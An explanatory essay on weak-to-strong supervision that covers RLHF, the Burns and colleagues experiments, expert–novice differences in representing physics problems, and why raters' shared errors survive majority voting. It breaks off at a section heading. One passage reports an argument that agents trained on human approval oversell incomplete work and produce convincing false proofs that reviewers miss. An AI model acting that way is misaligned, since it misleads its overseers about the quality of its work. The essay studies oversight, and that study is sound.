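# Expertise differences in kind and the errors that weak supervisors pass on to stronger learners

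## What happens when a less expert supervisor teaches a stronger learner

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong learner on the judgements of a weak supervisor, a person or model less capable than the learner. People do this whenever they train an AI system by rating its answers in a subject where it already outperforms them. Researchers reproduce this on a small scale by training a large language model (a program trained to predict text) on answers from a small one. A label is the answer or judgement that the supervisor gives for one training example.

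A learner picks up only some of a weak supervisor's mistakes. A strong learner trained on faulty labels often becomes more accurate than its supervisor, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the current theoretical account, in which the learner inherits the components of error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Two supervisors who make equally many mistakes can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to the same learner, depending on the kinds of mistakes they make. Older work in cognitive science is relevant here because it found that experts often see problems differently from novices, as well as solving them more reliably. Someone who sees a whole class of problems wrongly will mislabel them in the same way every time.

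### How judgements become a training signal

Developers train most chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. They first fine-tune a language model (train it further) on examples of good answers. Next, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes, human raters compare outputs for the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores any answer with a single number. In the last stage, the language model learns to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The reward model stands in for the raters during this stage and scores answers that no rater has read.

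Any regularity in the ratings can become part of the training target. If raters tend to favour answers that sound confident, a reward model that predicts their choices well will score such answers higher. The standard method has no specific defence against this, because it treats disagreement among raters as noise around one fixed preference. The Bradley–Terry model, a common statistical tool, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. With enough comparisons, the estimated scores settle on whatever preferences the raters have in common, including any mistakes they share.

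RLHF works well when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but in several fields it is now unclear whether even specialists can. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. Its score was lower at first because the team had marked several more answers wrong. When the physicists rechecked their own solutions to those problems, they found subtle errors, and their corrected solutions agreed with the agent's in every case.

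Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They took 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts, on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, and asked physicists to find out why. The physicists traced the failure to the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, to the grading in 4 and to the model in 8. When a strong model disagrees with an expert's answer key, then, the question or the key may be at fault. The result does not estimate how often experts err, because the sample included only apparent failures and the 86 cases include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answer keys. Both studies concern tests rather than training, but Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising a model against flawed questions risks reinforcing incorrect behaviour and penalising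 correct reasoning.

According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only the highest-quality annotations still improve them.

### The experiment of Burns and colleagues

This problem is hard to study with human supervisors, because nobody can score a learner on questions whose answers nobody knows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, studies an analogous problem in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. The researchers chose tasks with known correct answers, which they used to score the learner but not to train it.

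1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it answer a fresh set of examples, and keep its answers, right or wrong, as labels.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong learner.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do at the task when its training signal is sound.

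The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the learner covers:

PGR = (learner − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the learner 70% and the ceiling model 80%. Then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A learner that did no better than its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1.

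PGR is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many of the supervisor's mistakes the learner inherited. On 100 test questions, the supervisor in this example makes 40 mistakes and the learner makes 30. The learner may have corrected 10 of the supervisor's mistakes and kept the other 30, or it may have corrected 25, kept 15 and added 15 of its own. Both cases give a PGR of 0.5, and distinguishing them requires looking at the individual answers.

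Before the experiment, it was plausible that a large model fine-tuned on a small model's labels would simply become a good copy of the small one, because fine-tuning rewards the learner for reproducing the labels, mistakes included. But Burns and colleagues argued that a large pretrained model already has good representations of many of the tasks. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, should also have some internal representation of whether a piece of code does what the user asked for. On this view, the supervisor only has to draw out an ability the learner already has, and imperfect labels may be enough for that.

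The team used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. For language they took 22 standard datasets, covering ethics, common sense, inference, sentiment and other areas, and turned each into a two-way choice. The learner beat its supervisor almost everywhere. Even with very weak supervisors PGR exceeded 20%, and for the largest learners it was often above 50%. (On chess puzzles, a third setting, results were more mixed.)

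Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of several responses human raters had preferred, on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when supervisor and learner were fairly close in size. This is the setting nearest to actual RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work would probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability. The results are limited as evidence about human error, because the ground truth consisted of human preferences, so a mistake common to the raters counted as a correct answer.

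These numbers are now out of date, and later sections cover the work that followed. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat preferences, using methods that AI agents had devised. Earlier methods tuned by hand had reached 0.23 at best. When the team applied one of the successful methods to a production model, the gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

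Burns and colleagues named two reasons the analogy with human supervisors may not hold. The pretraining data contained a lot of human writing, probably including material close to the test tasks, so the abilities they drew out may have been unusually easy to reach. Small models may also make different types of mistakes from people. The design raises a further doubt. The supervisor and learner shared the same general architecture and pretraining data, so they plausibly encoded the tasks in similar ways, and the larger one was mostly just better. The experiment did not test this, and a human rater does not share a language model's architecture or training data.

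### Differences in degree and in kind

A representation is the set of features and categories in which a person or model encodes a problem before solving it. Two parties differ in degree when they use the same representation but one is more accurate or looks further ahead. They differ in kind when they use different representations, so one draws distinctions the other does not. In the standard example from physics, novices tend to group problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, that are visible in the wording or picture. Experts tend to group them by deep structure, the principle that governs the solution, such as conservation of energy. Most real pairs of supervisor and learner probably differ in both ways.

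The distinction matters because the two differences lead to different mistakes. Random errors come from neither difference and can't be predicted from the problem, as when a rater means to choose the left-hand answer and clicks on the right. A systematic error recurs on an identifiable class of problems. Burns and colleagues describe the labels in their experiment as biased in this sense, because the mistakes came from the small model's lack of capability and varied with the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than mistakes spread evenly across the data. They did not examine which of the following two causes produced the mistakes.

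An error of depth occurs because the problem needs more steps than the supervisor can follow. For example, a reviewer loses track of the argument in a long proof and passes it, although line thirty is false. An error of representation occurs because the supervisor sorts problems by the wrong features or doesn't know the right ones. A student who sees a ramp, for instance, expects a calculation of forces and marks down a correct solution that uses energy.

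Automatic graders also make errors of representation, and these are easy to inspect. Ansari and colleagues examined one program that compares the written form of two formulas. It gave no credit to a model that answered P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18, although the two expressions are equal. More computing time would not have prevented this error.

A single wrong label seldom shows what caused it. The reviewer who passed the false proof may have got lost, or may never have learned that the step in line thirty needs a justification. The two causes should be distinguishable over many examples, because errors of depth should become more frequent as solutions get longer, while errors of representation should cluster around a type of problem at any length. This prediction comes from the definitions rather than from experiments.

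In a more extreme case, the supervisor lacks a distinction altogether. For example, a code reviewer might never have heard of timing attacks, in which an intruder works out a secret from how long a program takes to respond. This reviewer will give the same rating to two password checkers that differ only in whether they leak information this way. Once everything the reviewer takes into account is held fixed, the rating carries no information about the leak, and a million more ratings from the same reviewer would add none. A learner that writes leaky code and a learner that avoids it therefore fit the ratings equally well. Which of the two results from training must depend on something else, most likely what the learner picked up in earlier training.

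*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats a related situation mathematically. It represents an evaluator's belief about an AI system's behaviour as a vector, a list of numbers giving the strength the evaluator believes each feature of the behaviour has. The evaluator's feedback reflects these believed features, which may differ from the real ones. The ambiguity about what the evaluator values disappears when the model of beliefs is "complete", in particular when the belief vectors for all possible observations can be scaled and added together to produce every combination of features that can occur in the environment. The code reviewer's beliefs don't meet this condition, because leaks vary from program to program but their strength in those beliefs is always zero. The feedback therefore doesn't show how much the reviewer would mind a leak after learning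 what one is.

### Systematic human error as a research problem

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, includes errors of this sort in its research agenda. AISI's *Cognitive Science* page lists the assumptions behind the problem. An AI model produces text, code or actions whose quality someone could in theory establish, even if it is not apparent at the time. One or more human raters state which outputs they prefer, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and developers use these preferences to align the model, that is, to make it behave as people intend. The model has more expertise in the task than the raters. Other AI systems may assist the raters, but they are also less expert than the model. The problem is how to get a model whose outputs are actually good when the raters are less expert than it is.

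AISI's agenda lists several sources of systematic error: idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. Its example of a capability gap is code that human judges cannot evaluate by reading, because they cannot tell whether or how it will run. It suggests trying measures such as weighting each judgement by the rater's confidence, allowing more time for reflection, and giving raters an AI assistant.

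These proposals should work better on some errors than on others. More time should help with errors of depth, and so should breaking a long problem into short ones, the idea behind much of scalable oversight. Neither teaches the code reviewer what a timing attack is. Confidence weighting seems even less useful in that case, because a rater who does not know that a distinction exists has no reason to feel unsure. An assistant might do better, provided it draws the distinction itself and can explain it. These predictions are all inferred from how the errors arise.

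In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), several of them at AISI, name five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with context; their values differ and are open to dispute; their attention and capacity for work are limited; they have limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise; and they struggle to check work beyond their own knowledge, which the paper calls "expertise-limited verification". This section concerns the last, which covers both reviewers who cannot follow a solution to its end and reviewers who do not know what to look for. Contested values fall outside AISI's formulation of the problem, which assumes that there is a fact about which output is better. Biased judgement overlaps with that problem but does not require a gap in expertise. In a separate workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI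 Alignment*, Voudouris and colleagues point out that irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences and anchors skew their numerical estimates, and that researchers have rarely applied this literature to the rating of open-ended text.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". They argue that an AI agent trained on flawed judgements will make mistakes at such tasks that later human review is unlikely to catch. Their main concern is agents that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the faults that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the person who checks the finished work tends to miss the same errors as the people who supplied the labels. They offer this as an argument, with examples of current models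 overselling incomplete work and producing convincing but false proofs. They say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect them to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

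## How experts and novices represent the same problem

The claim that experts and novices see different problems in the same text rests largely on research into introductory mechanics. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) described four small experiments on how people classify textbook problems before solving them. Later researchers have had trouble repeating the main result, and the reasons bear on when a supervisor's view of a problem is likely to cause mistakes.

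### The four experiments of Chi, Feltovich and Glaser

The experts in the first experiment were eight advanced PhD students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person received 24 textbook problems on cards and sorted them into groups by how similar their solutions would be. Nobody could use pencil and paper, so they had to judge the problems without working them out. They then sorted the cards again and explained their groups.

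Experts sorted the problems into 8.4 groups on average and novices into 8.6, and both sorted them in nearly the same way the second time. Experts took longer over the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for novices. But experts and novices put different problems together. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired a problem about a spring with one about an inclined plane, because both can be solved using conservation of energy.

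The labels followed the same pattern. Six experts had a group for Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and six had one for energy principles, while no novice had either. Four novices had a group for inclined planes, and no expert did. But experts and novices shared 5 of the 20 labels, and "angular motion" was one of the four largest categories for both.

For the second experiment, Chi and colleagues assembled 20 problems in which they roughly crossed surface features with deep structure, so that each kind of object appeared with more than one physical law. Two of the problems describe, in the same words, a man lowering himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. In one, the task is to find the tension in the rope, which calls for an analysis of forces. In the other, the task is to find how fast he hits the ground, which the researchers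 classed as an energy problem.

Chi and colleagues reported the results through four individual sorters. A novice with one mechanics course put both rope problems in a group that he described as always having a block hanging down. A graduate student and a professor each separated the two problems. A fourth-year physics undergraduate was between the novice and the experts. He recognised principles but subdivided them by object, with separate groups for force problems with springs and those with pulleys, and he put both rope problems in the pulley group. The novice also filed two problems under "conservation of energy" because their stories mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. The researchers had written those two problems to catch this mistake.

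The crossed design is good, but one novice is very little evidence. The answer key was also partly subjective. Some problems have two valid solutions, and an assistant, a final-year engineering student, had listed each of these problems under the law that he thought gave the simplest or most elegant solution. The graduate student's answers differed from the key on four problems and the professor's on only one, but the professor had already spent considerable time on the same problems for another of the experiments.

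The third experiment examined what people know about a category. Two experts and two novices had three minutes to say everything they could about each of 20 category labels. On inclined planes, both novices and experts talked about blocks and friction. Chi and colleagues then rewrote these statements as if–then rules. The experts' rules tended to lead to a method, such as using conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth, while the novices' rules tended to lead to a quantity to look for, such as the mass of the block. One novice stated several conditions with no consequence, such as that the block might have an initial speed.

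In the fourth experiment, two physicists who had often taught mechanics and two novices with an A in the subject read the 20 crossed problems and described their "basic approach" to each. The physicists named a principle almost every time and seemed to disagree on only three problems. When asked what had led them to their approach, they cited things the text did not state outright, such as a "before and after" situation or the absence of external forces. The novices cited objects and terms from the text, such as friction, gravity and pulleys. "Spring" was the only feature that both pairs mentioned. In a separate task, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices', so experts apparently start from the same words and infer more from them.

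Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to showing that experts draw distinctions that novices do not. But part of the gap may exist because novices know less physics, which would lower their accuracy however they grouped the problems. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, found that less successful novices also lacked factual knowledge, and that novices in general tended not to know when to apply what they had learned.

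### Overlap between experts and novices

Surface features still affect experts. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) asked people to decide whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on deep structure, but they did clearly worse when surface similarity was present. Novices relied mainly on surface features, though under some conditions they also used deep structure. In a second experiment, the researchers compared novices who had the same amount of experience but reasoned differently. Those who used principles more categorised problems much as experts did and scored higher at solving them.

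Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, found a wide spread of ability among students at the same level. They asked 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and 7 faculty members to categorize 25 problems. The introductory students came from one calculus-based class, mostly for future engineers, mathematicians and physicists, and two algebra-based classes, mostly for students heading into health professions. A category counted as good if it was based on the physical principle needed for the solution. Students in the calculus class put 34.4% of the problems in good categories on average, compared with 18.7% for an algebra class given the same problems. Graduate students, whom Chi and colleagues had used as their experts, did better than the calculus class, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The gap between faculty and graduate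 students was larger than the gap between graduate students and the calculus class.

The table gives the percentage of people who used each category in 1981 and in two of Mason and Singh's classes.

| Category | Novices, 1981 (8 people) | Experts, 1981 (8 people) | Algebra class (114 people) | Calculus class (180 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50 | 0 | 19 | 18 |
| Springs | 75 | 25 | 52 | 30 |
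| Pulleys | 37.5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Newton's second law | 0 | 75 | 19 | 38 |
| Energy principles | 0 | 75 | 35 | 73 |
| Momentum principles | 25 | 75 | 33 | 64 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because most of the 1981 problems are lost and these two classes sorted new ones. The third class sorted the seven surviving problems along with others. On those seven, 18% of its students used Newton's second law as a category and 31% used energy principles, whereas none of the 1981 novices used either. Mason and Singh suggest that the eight volunteers of 1981 may no longer have been taking the course and may have forgotten some of it.

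A student's labels can also understate what the student knows. In interviews, one introductory student explained that he preferred the label "friction" to "Newton's law" because the broader term seemed vague when so many problems involve forces. Professors often made groups for friction and tension too, but they put the same problems under a principle as well. So the professors had the students' categories and further ones, and were more confident that the broad ones were useful.

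Some novices may be able to apply expert categories they would not come up with themselves. *Novices Perform Like Experts on a Closed Card Sort but Not an Open Card Sort*, a human factors study, found that novices tended to match experts' sorting when they were given the categories, but not when they had to make up their own. If this holds for rating, a list of what to look for could remove some errors of representation without years of training. The code reviewer in the previous section, who had never heard of timing attacks, might notice one if a checklist included "leaks information through running time". However, sorting cards into labelled groups is much easier than finding a flaw in a program, so the study only suggests that a checklist might help.

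### Why replications often fail

By 2012 the 1981 paper had more than 3,000 citations, and researchers had used its approach to study expertise in clinical psychology, wine tasting, dinosaurs and Star Wars. But Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) report in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* that most attempts to repeat the physics result failed. They base this on an informal survey of colleagues, since journals rarely publish null results.

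Their own experiment had 18 physics professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems. Earlier researchers had compared the names of categories or graded them against an ideal. Wolf and colleagues wanted a measure that did not assume in advance what an expert sort looks like, so they compared which problems each person had put together. For each sorter r, they counted the number of groups, X<sup>r</sup><sub>ij</sub>, that contain both problem i and problem j. The distance between two sorters r and s is then

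d<sub>rs</sub> = ½ Σ<sub>i,j</sub> |X<sup>r</sup><sub>ij</sub> − X<sup>s</sup><sub>ij</sub>|

The team measured the difference between two people's sorts as the number of pairings that one would have to add or remove to turn one sort into the other. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. Two directions accounted for about 87% of the variation. The larger one separated "stackers", who make a few big groups and often put a problem in more than one, from "spreaders", who make many small groups. This difference had nothing to do with physics. Expertise appeared only in the second direction. The professors and novices did differ, but people's general sorting habits could easily hide that difference in a small study.

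Sorting results also depend on the choice of problems. Wolf and colleagues describe earlier work by Veldhuis, who had 94 introductory students, 5 intermediate students and 20 professors sort four sets of problems. One set imitated the set Chi and colleagues used and another was a similar collection of textbook exercises, and neither gave a clear result. The other two sets crossed surface features with principles, so that each problem had exactly one of each. The professors sorted these two sets by principle, as Chi and colleagues had found, but the novices' sorting was more complex than grouping by surface features.

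In a second paper, *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) checked how well many small subsets of their 50 problems separated the professors from the novices. A few carefully chosen problems were enough. According to Wolf's dissertation, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012), the best subsets drew on many textbook chapters, called for different solution processes, and consisted of easy problems. Wolf says that a successful card set has to be "rigged" in these three respects. He selected the subsets from existing sorts and did not ask anyone to sort them afresh, so some of their apparent ability to separate the groups may be luck.

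If experts and novices really represent problems differently, the 1981 result should depend somewhat on the problem set, although such dependence could also mean that the result is fragile. Suppose that every ramp problem in a set is an energy problem and every pulley problem is a force problem. Sorting by object and sorting by principle will then give identical groups, so nobody can tell from the groups which one a person is doing. The difference can show only when the set includes problems whose surface features don't match the principle. Similarly, a supervisor who goes by surface features should give good labels where those features match the principle and bad ones elsewhere. The damage to a learner would then depend on how common the mismatches are in the training data. These claims about supervisors and learners are inferences, because none of these researchers had novices label anything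 for a learner.

Wolf found that easy problems separated experts from novices better than hard ones did. If novices differed from experts only in how many steps they could follow, hard problems should have separated the two best. The result counts somewhat against a pure difference in degree, although hard problems may simply make everyone's sorting more erratic.

AI models seem closer to experts than to novices in this comparison. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to sort 60 exam questions by similarity of solution. The model grouped them by solution method rather than by the objects described. In a separate test on an elevator problem, asking the model to act like an undergraduate changed its tone but hardly affected its method. This is weak evidence about how the model represents problems. Kortemeyer judged the categories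 himself, and no students sorted the same questions. Groups such as "fluids and buoyancy" or "circuits" also correspond closely to textbook chapters, so a model could produce them by recognising the topic.

### Reorganised concepts or coordinated pieces

Psychologists disagree about what changes when a novice becomes an expert. Susan Carey, who studies how children's concepts develop, holds that learning can reorganise the concepts themselves. For example, young children may have a single concept where adults have two, weight and density, and more information stated in terms of that single concept won't teach them the distinction. Michelene Chi, the sorting study's first author, reached a related view in her later work, arguing that beginners often place a concept in the wrong basic category. They think of heat or electric current as a substance, while physicists understand it as a process,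 and they have to move the concept to a new category before they can reason about it properly.

Andrea diSessa gives a different account in *Toward an Epistemology of Physics* (1993). In his view, novices have many small intuitions, which he calls phenomenological primitives, rather than a coherent wrong theory that they need to replace. One example is the sense that more effort produces more result. Each intuition is useful in some situations, and the wording or appearance of a problem determines which ones come to mind. Novices become experts mostly by learning which intuitions to use where and connecting them to the formal laws.

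The two accounts predict different mistakes. If a novice has a misplaced concept, the mistake should recur on every problem that involves the concept, however the problem is worded. If the novice has loosely connected pieces of knowledge, rewording the problem may bring up a different piece and a different answer. Asking a rater the same question in several ways could therefore expose errors of the second type, but would do little about a misplaced concept.

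The sorting studies bear on this dispute without settling it. Chi and colleagues took the match between people's first and second sorts as a sign that the categories were meaningful rather than improvised. But the second sort came right after the first, so people may simply have remembered their groups. Chi and colleagues acknowledged in the 1981 paper that novices may have made up their categories on the spot, but replied that similar labels kept appearing across different tasks. Wolf and colleagues prefer a model closer to diSessa's, in which a person puts simple intuitions together during the task and might sort the same cards differently on another day, but they did not have people come back to test this. Hardiman and colleagues found that novices use deep structure under some conditions, and Mason and Singh saw the same student produce both good and poor categories. Both findings fit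 more easily with diSessa's account, though a student who has reorganised only some concepts would also produce a mixture of categories.

### Old intuitions in people who know the science

In a 2012 paper, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, Shtulman and Valcarcel tested whether trained people are free of their old mistakes, as either account might lead one to expect. According to Scientific American, 150 college students judged 200 statements from fields such as astronomy, genetics and evolution. Half the statements agreed with untrained intuition and half conflicted with it, and the researchers measured speed and accuracy. For example, it is true and intuitive that the moon orbits the earth, while it is true but counterintuitive to anyone watching the sky that the earth orbits the sun.

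Students were slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, give the example that people take longer to confirm that bubbles have weight than that bricks do. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that the earlier intuition survives and that people have to suppress it to give the scientific answer. The delay alone does not prove this, since people may also be slower to confirm facts that they learned later and use less often.

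These participants were students who had learned some science, so the study does not directly show what happens in experts. However, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) found that professional physical scientists accepted more unfounded purpose-based explanations of nature when they had to answer quickly. Surface similarity also impaired the performance of the experts studied by Hardiman and colleagues, which is consistent with this finding, although ordinary distraction might equally explain it.

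If experts do keep their old intuitions, a supervisor who represents a problem correctly may still make a novice's mistakes when in a hurry. Such mistakes would be systematic, because many hurried raters would follow the same intuition and err in the same direction. Extra time should reduce these mistakes, as it should reduce errors of depth.

### Tests for a difference in kind

Different sorting is the most direct sign that two people use different representations, but it leaves open whether they also make different mistakes. A simple model from the theory of testing, the Rasch model, helps to say what further evidence would be needed. It gives each person p one ability, θ<sub>p</sub>, and each problem i one difficulty, b<sub>i</sub>, which is the same for everybody:

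P(p solves i) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>p</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>)</sup>)

This model is one way to make a pure difference in degree precise. Under the model, people with equal ability have the same chance of success on each problem, so if equally accurate people get different problems wrong, the difference can only be due to chance. A less able person also never has a better chance than a more able one on any problem. If novices reliably beat experts on some class of problems, that would contradict the model.

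Neither pattern would be enough to show that representation is the cause. A student who is good at algebra and one who reads diagrams well could be equally accurate but make different mistakes, even if they grouped problems the same way. To suggest that representation is the cause, the mistakes would also have to cluster in problems where surface features and deep structure conflict.

Sorting studies in physics give reasonably good evidence that experts and novices represent problems differently. Given a suitable set of problems, professors and beginning students group them differently, and experts mention features that novices leave out. The contrast is much less sharp than in the 1981 study, and many people fall in between. Experts and novices could still differ in kind, since a person can acquire new distinctions one at a time.

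The evidence on mistakes is much thinner. None of these studies compared experts and novices at equal accuracy. The second experiment by Hardiman and colleagues comes closest, because it compared novices who had equal experience but reasoned differently. However, those who used principles also solved more problems. None of the studies reported a reversal, in which beginners answer a question correctly more often than experts. Mason and Singh do describe a suggestive result by Reif and Allen, who asked physics professors at Berkeley about a swinging pendulum. Many said that its acceleration is zero at the lowest point. That is true of a block on a spring as it passes its midpoint, but a pendulum bob moves along a curve and so is still accelerating towards the pivot. Mason and Singh think the professors were using stored knowledge about a class of problems instead of reasoning about the case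 in front of them. A beginner without that knowledge could not make the mistake in this way, but nothing suggests that beginners would answer the question correctly more often than the professors did.

Supervisors must also judge other people's solutions, which none of these participants did. A student who groups both rope problems under "hanging block" may still recognise a correct energy solution when someone else writes it out. A direct test would give students and physicists correct and incorrect solutions to crossed problems and ask them to mark each one. If representation matters for supervision, students should wrongly reject sound solutions, and accept unsound ones, mainly on problems whose surface features suggest the wrong principle. Until someone runs such a test, the physics evidence supports a difference in how people group problems, but a resulting difference in the labels they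 would give a learner remains an inference.

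## Why scattered mistakes cancel out and shared mistakes do not

A common remedy for unreliable judges is to ask several of them and go with the majority. This works well if the judges make mistakes on different cases and badly if they make them on the same ones. The same is true in training, because a learner also pools many imperfect judgements.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose eleven raters each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a solution is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one rater's mistake on a case does not make another's more likely. The chance that at least six of them are right is

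Σ<sub>k=6…11</sub> C(11, k) × 0.7<sup>k</sup> × 0.3<sup>11−k</sup> ≈ 0.92

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from eleven. The majority is therefore right about 92% of the time. With 101 such raters it would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

Now suppose that all the raters misread the same 20% of cases and make independent mistakes on the rest. Each rater can still be right 70% of the time by getting 87.5% of the other cases right (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). A majority vote of eleven raters gets almost all of those other cases right and all of the misread ones wrong, so it scores just under 80%. Adding raters cannot raise the score above 80%, because each new rater misreads the same cases.

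When raters share a misreading, their agreement is a poor guide to whether they are right. A unanimous verdict from eleven independent raters is wrong only about once in 11,000 times. Eleven raters with a shared misreading are unanimous on the 20% of cases they all misread and on another 18% that they judge correctly, so their unanimous verdicts are wrong slightly more often than right. A developer who rechecked only the cases on which raters disagreed would never find the shared mistakes.

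Most real overlap is partial. For numerical ratings, let σ² be the variance of each rater's error and ρ the correlation between any two raters' errors. The variance of the average of n ratings is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding raters reduces the error from independent mistakes but not the error from shared ones. If the correlation between raters' errors is only 0.2, the average of any number of raters is no more precise than the average of five independent ones.

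Raters can also do badly on a class of cases without favouring a particular wrong answer. If they guessed on the hard 20% instead of misreading it, the majority vote of a large group would be right on about half of those cases and about 90% overall. If each rater was right on even 55% of the hard cases, the majority vote of a large enough group would be right on nearly all of them. On a yes-or-no question, voting amplifies whichever answer most raters tend to give on that kind of case. Reviewers who get lost in long proofs and guess should therefore do less damage than reviewers who get lost and always pass the proof, even though both make errors of depth.

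### The assumption of independence

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. If every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the votes are independent, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

Researchers who collect labels from many people often use a more refined method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives each rater j a table of error rates, π<sup>j</sup><sub>kl</sub>, the chance that this rater answers l when the truth is k. Starting from a rough guess at the true answers, the method estimates each rater's table, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats. Careless raters end up with little weight. If the truth is k, the model takes the probability of the raters' answers l<sub>1</sub>, …, l<sub>n</sub> to be

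π<sup>1</sup><sub>k l<sub>1</sub></sub> × π<sup>2</sup><sub>k l<sub>2</sub></sub> × … × π<sup>n</sup><sub>k l<sub>n</sub></sub>

Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the raters' mistakes are independent given the true answer. If the same feature of a problem misleads all of them, the method counts one mistake n times and assigns a very high probability to the wrong answer. Later models relax the independence assumption, but nobody can tell from the labels alone whether an answer that all the raters give is correct or a shared mistake.

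### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

A learner often sees only one label per example, so it pools evidence across similar examples. If someone flips 30% of the labels at random, most examples of any given kind still have the right label, and nothing about an example helps the learner predict whether its label is wrong. But if the wrong labels follow a pattern that the learner can detect, it will fit the labels better by adopting the pattern.

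In an appendix to their weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues tested this using SciQ, a set of science questions. They extracted the internal features that a mid-sized language model computed for each question. The supervisor and the learner were both linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and add up the results. The supervisor used only some of the features and the learner used all of them, so the learner could reproduce all the supervisor's answers by giving the other features zero weight. The supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labelled another 13,000 for the learner.

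The learner ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct. On questions with two possible answers, a learner that was always right would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so the extra agreement means the learner had copied mistakes.

The team then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. A learner trained on these became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, the team randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The learner was roughly as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips, so it filtered out the random mistakes but kept the supervisor's own. The experiment used one dataset and very simple learners, but it isolates the effect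 well.

In a second experiment, the researchers made several sets of labels for each of a range of language datasets. They gave each set exactly as many mistakes as a real small model had made and varied only which examples were wrong. They flipped the labels of random examples, of the longest prompts, of the shortest prompts, or of the examples on which a large model trained on ground truth was least sure or most confidently right. The share of the performance gap that the learner recovered varied widely across these equally accurate sets.

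The kind of mistake also affected how quickly the learner learned to reproduce it. The learner often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random. When they were the small model's own, it often improved at first and then began to reproduce them. It began much sooner when the mistakes were on the longest prompts, presumably because prompt length is easy to detect. When the prompt included the supervisor's label, which made imitation trivial, the learner gained almost nothing.

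None of these artificial patterns is a realistic model of human error. Burns and colleagues say that random noise is easy to overcome but very unlike the mistakes human supervisors would make. The length rule, by contrast, is too systematic, because it mislabels all of the longest prompts, whereas a tired rater would still get some of them right.

### A deaf child who signed better than his parents

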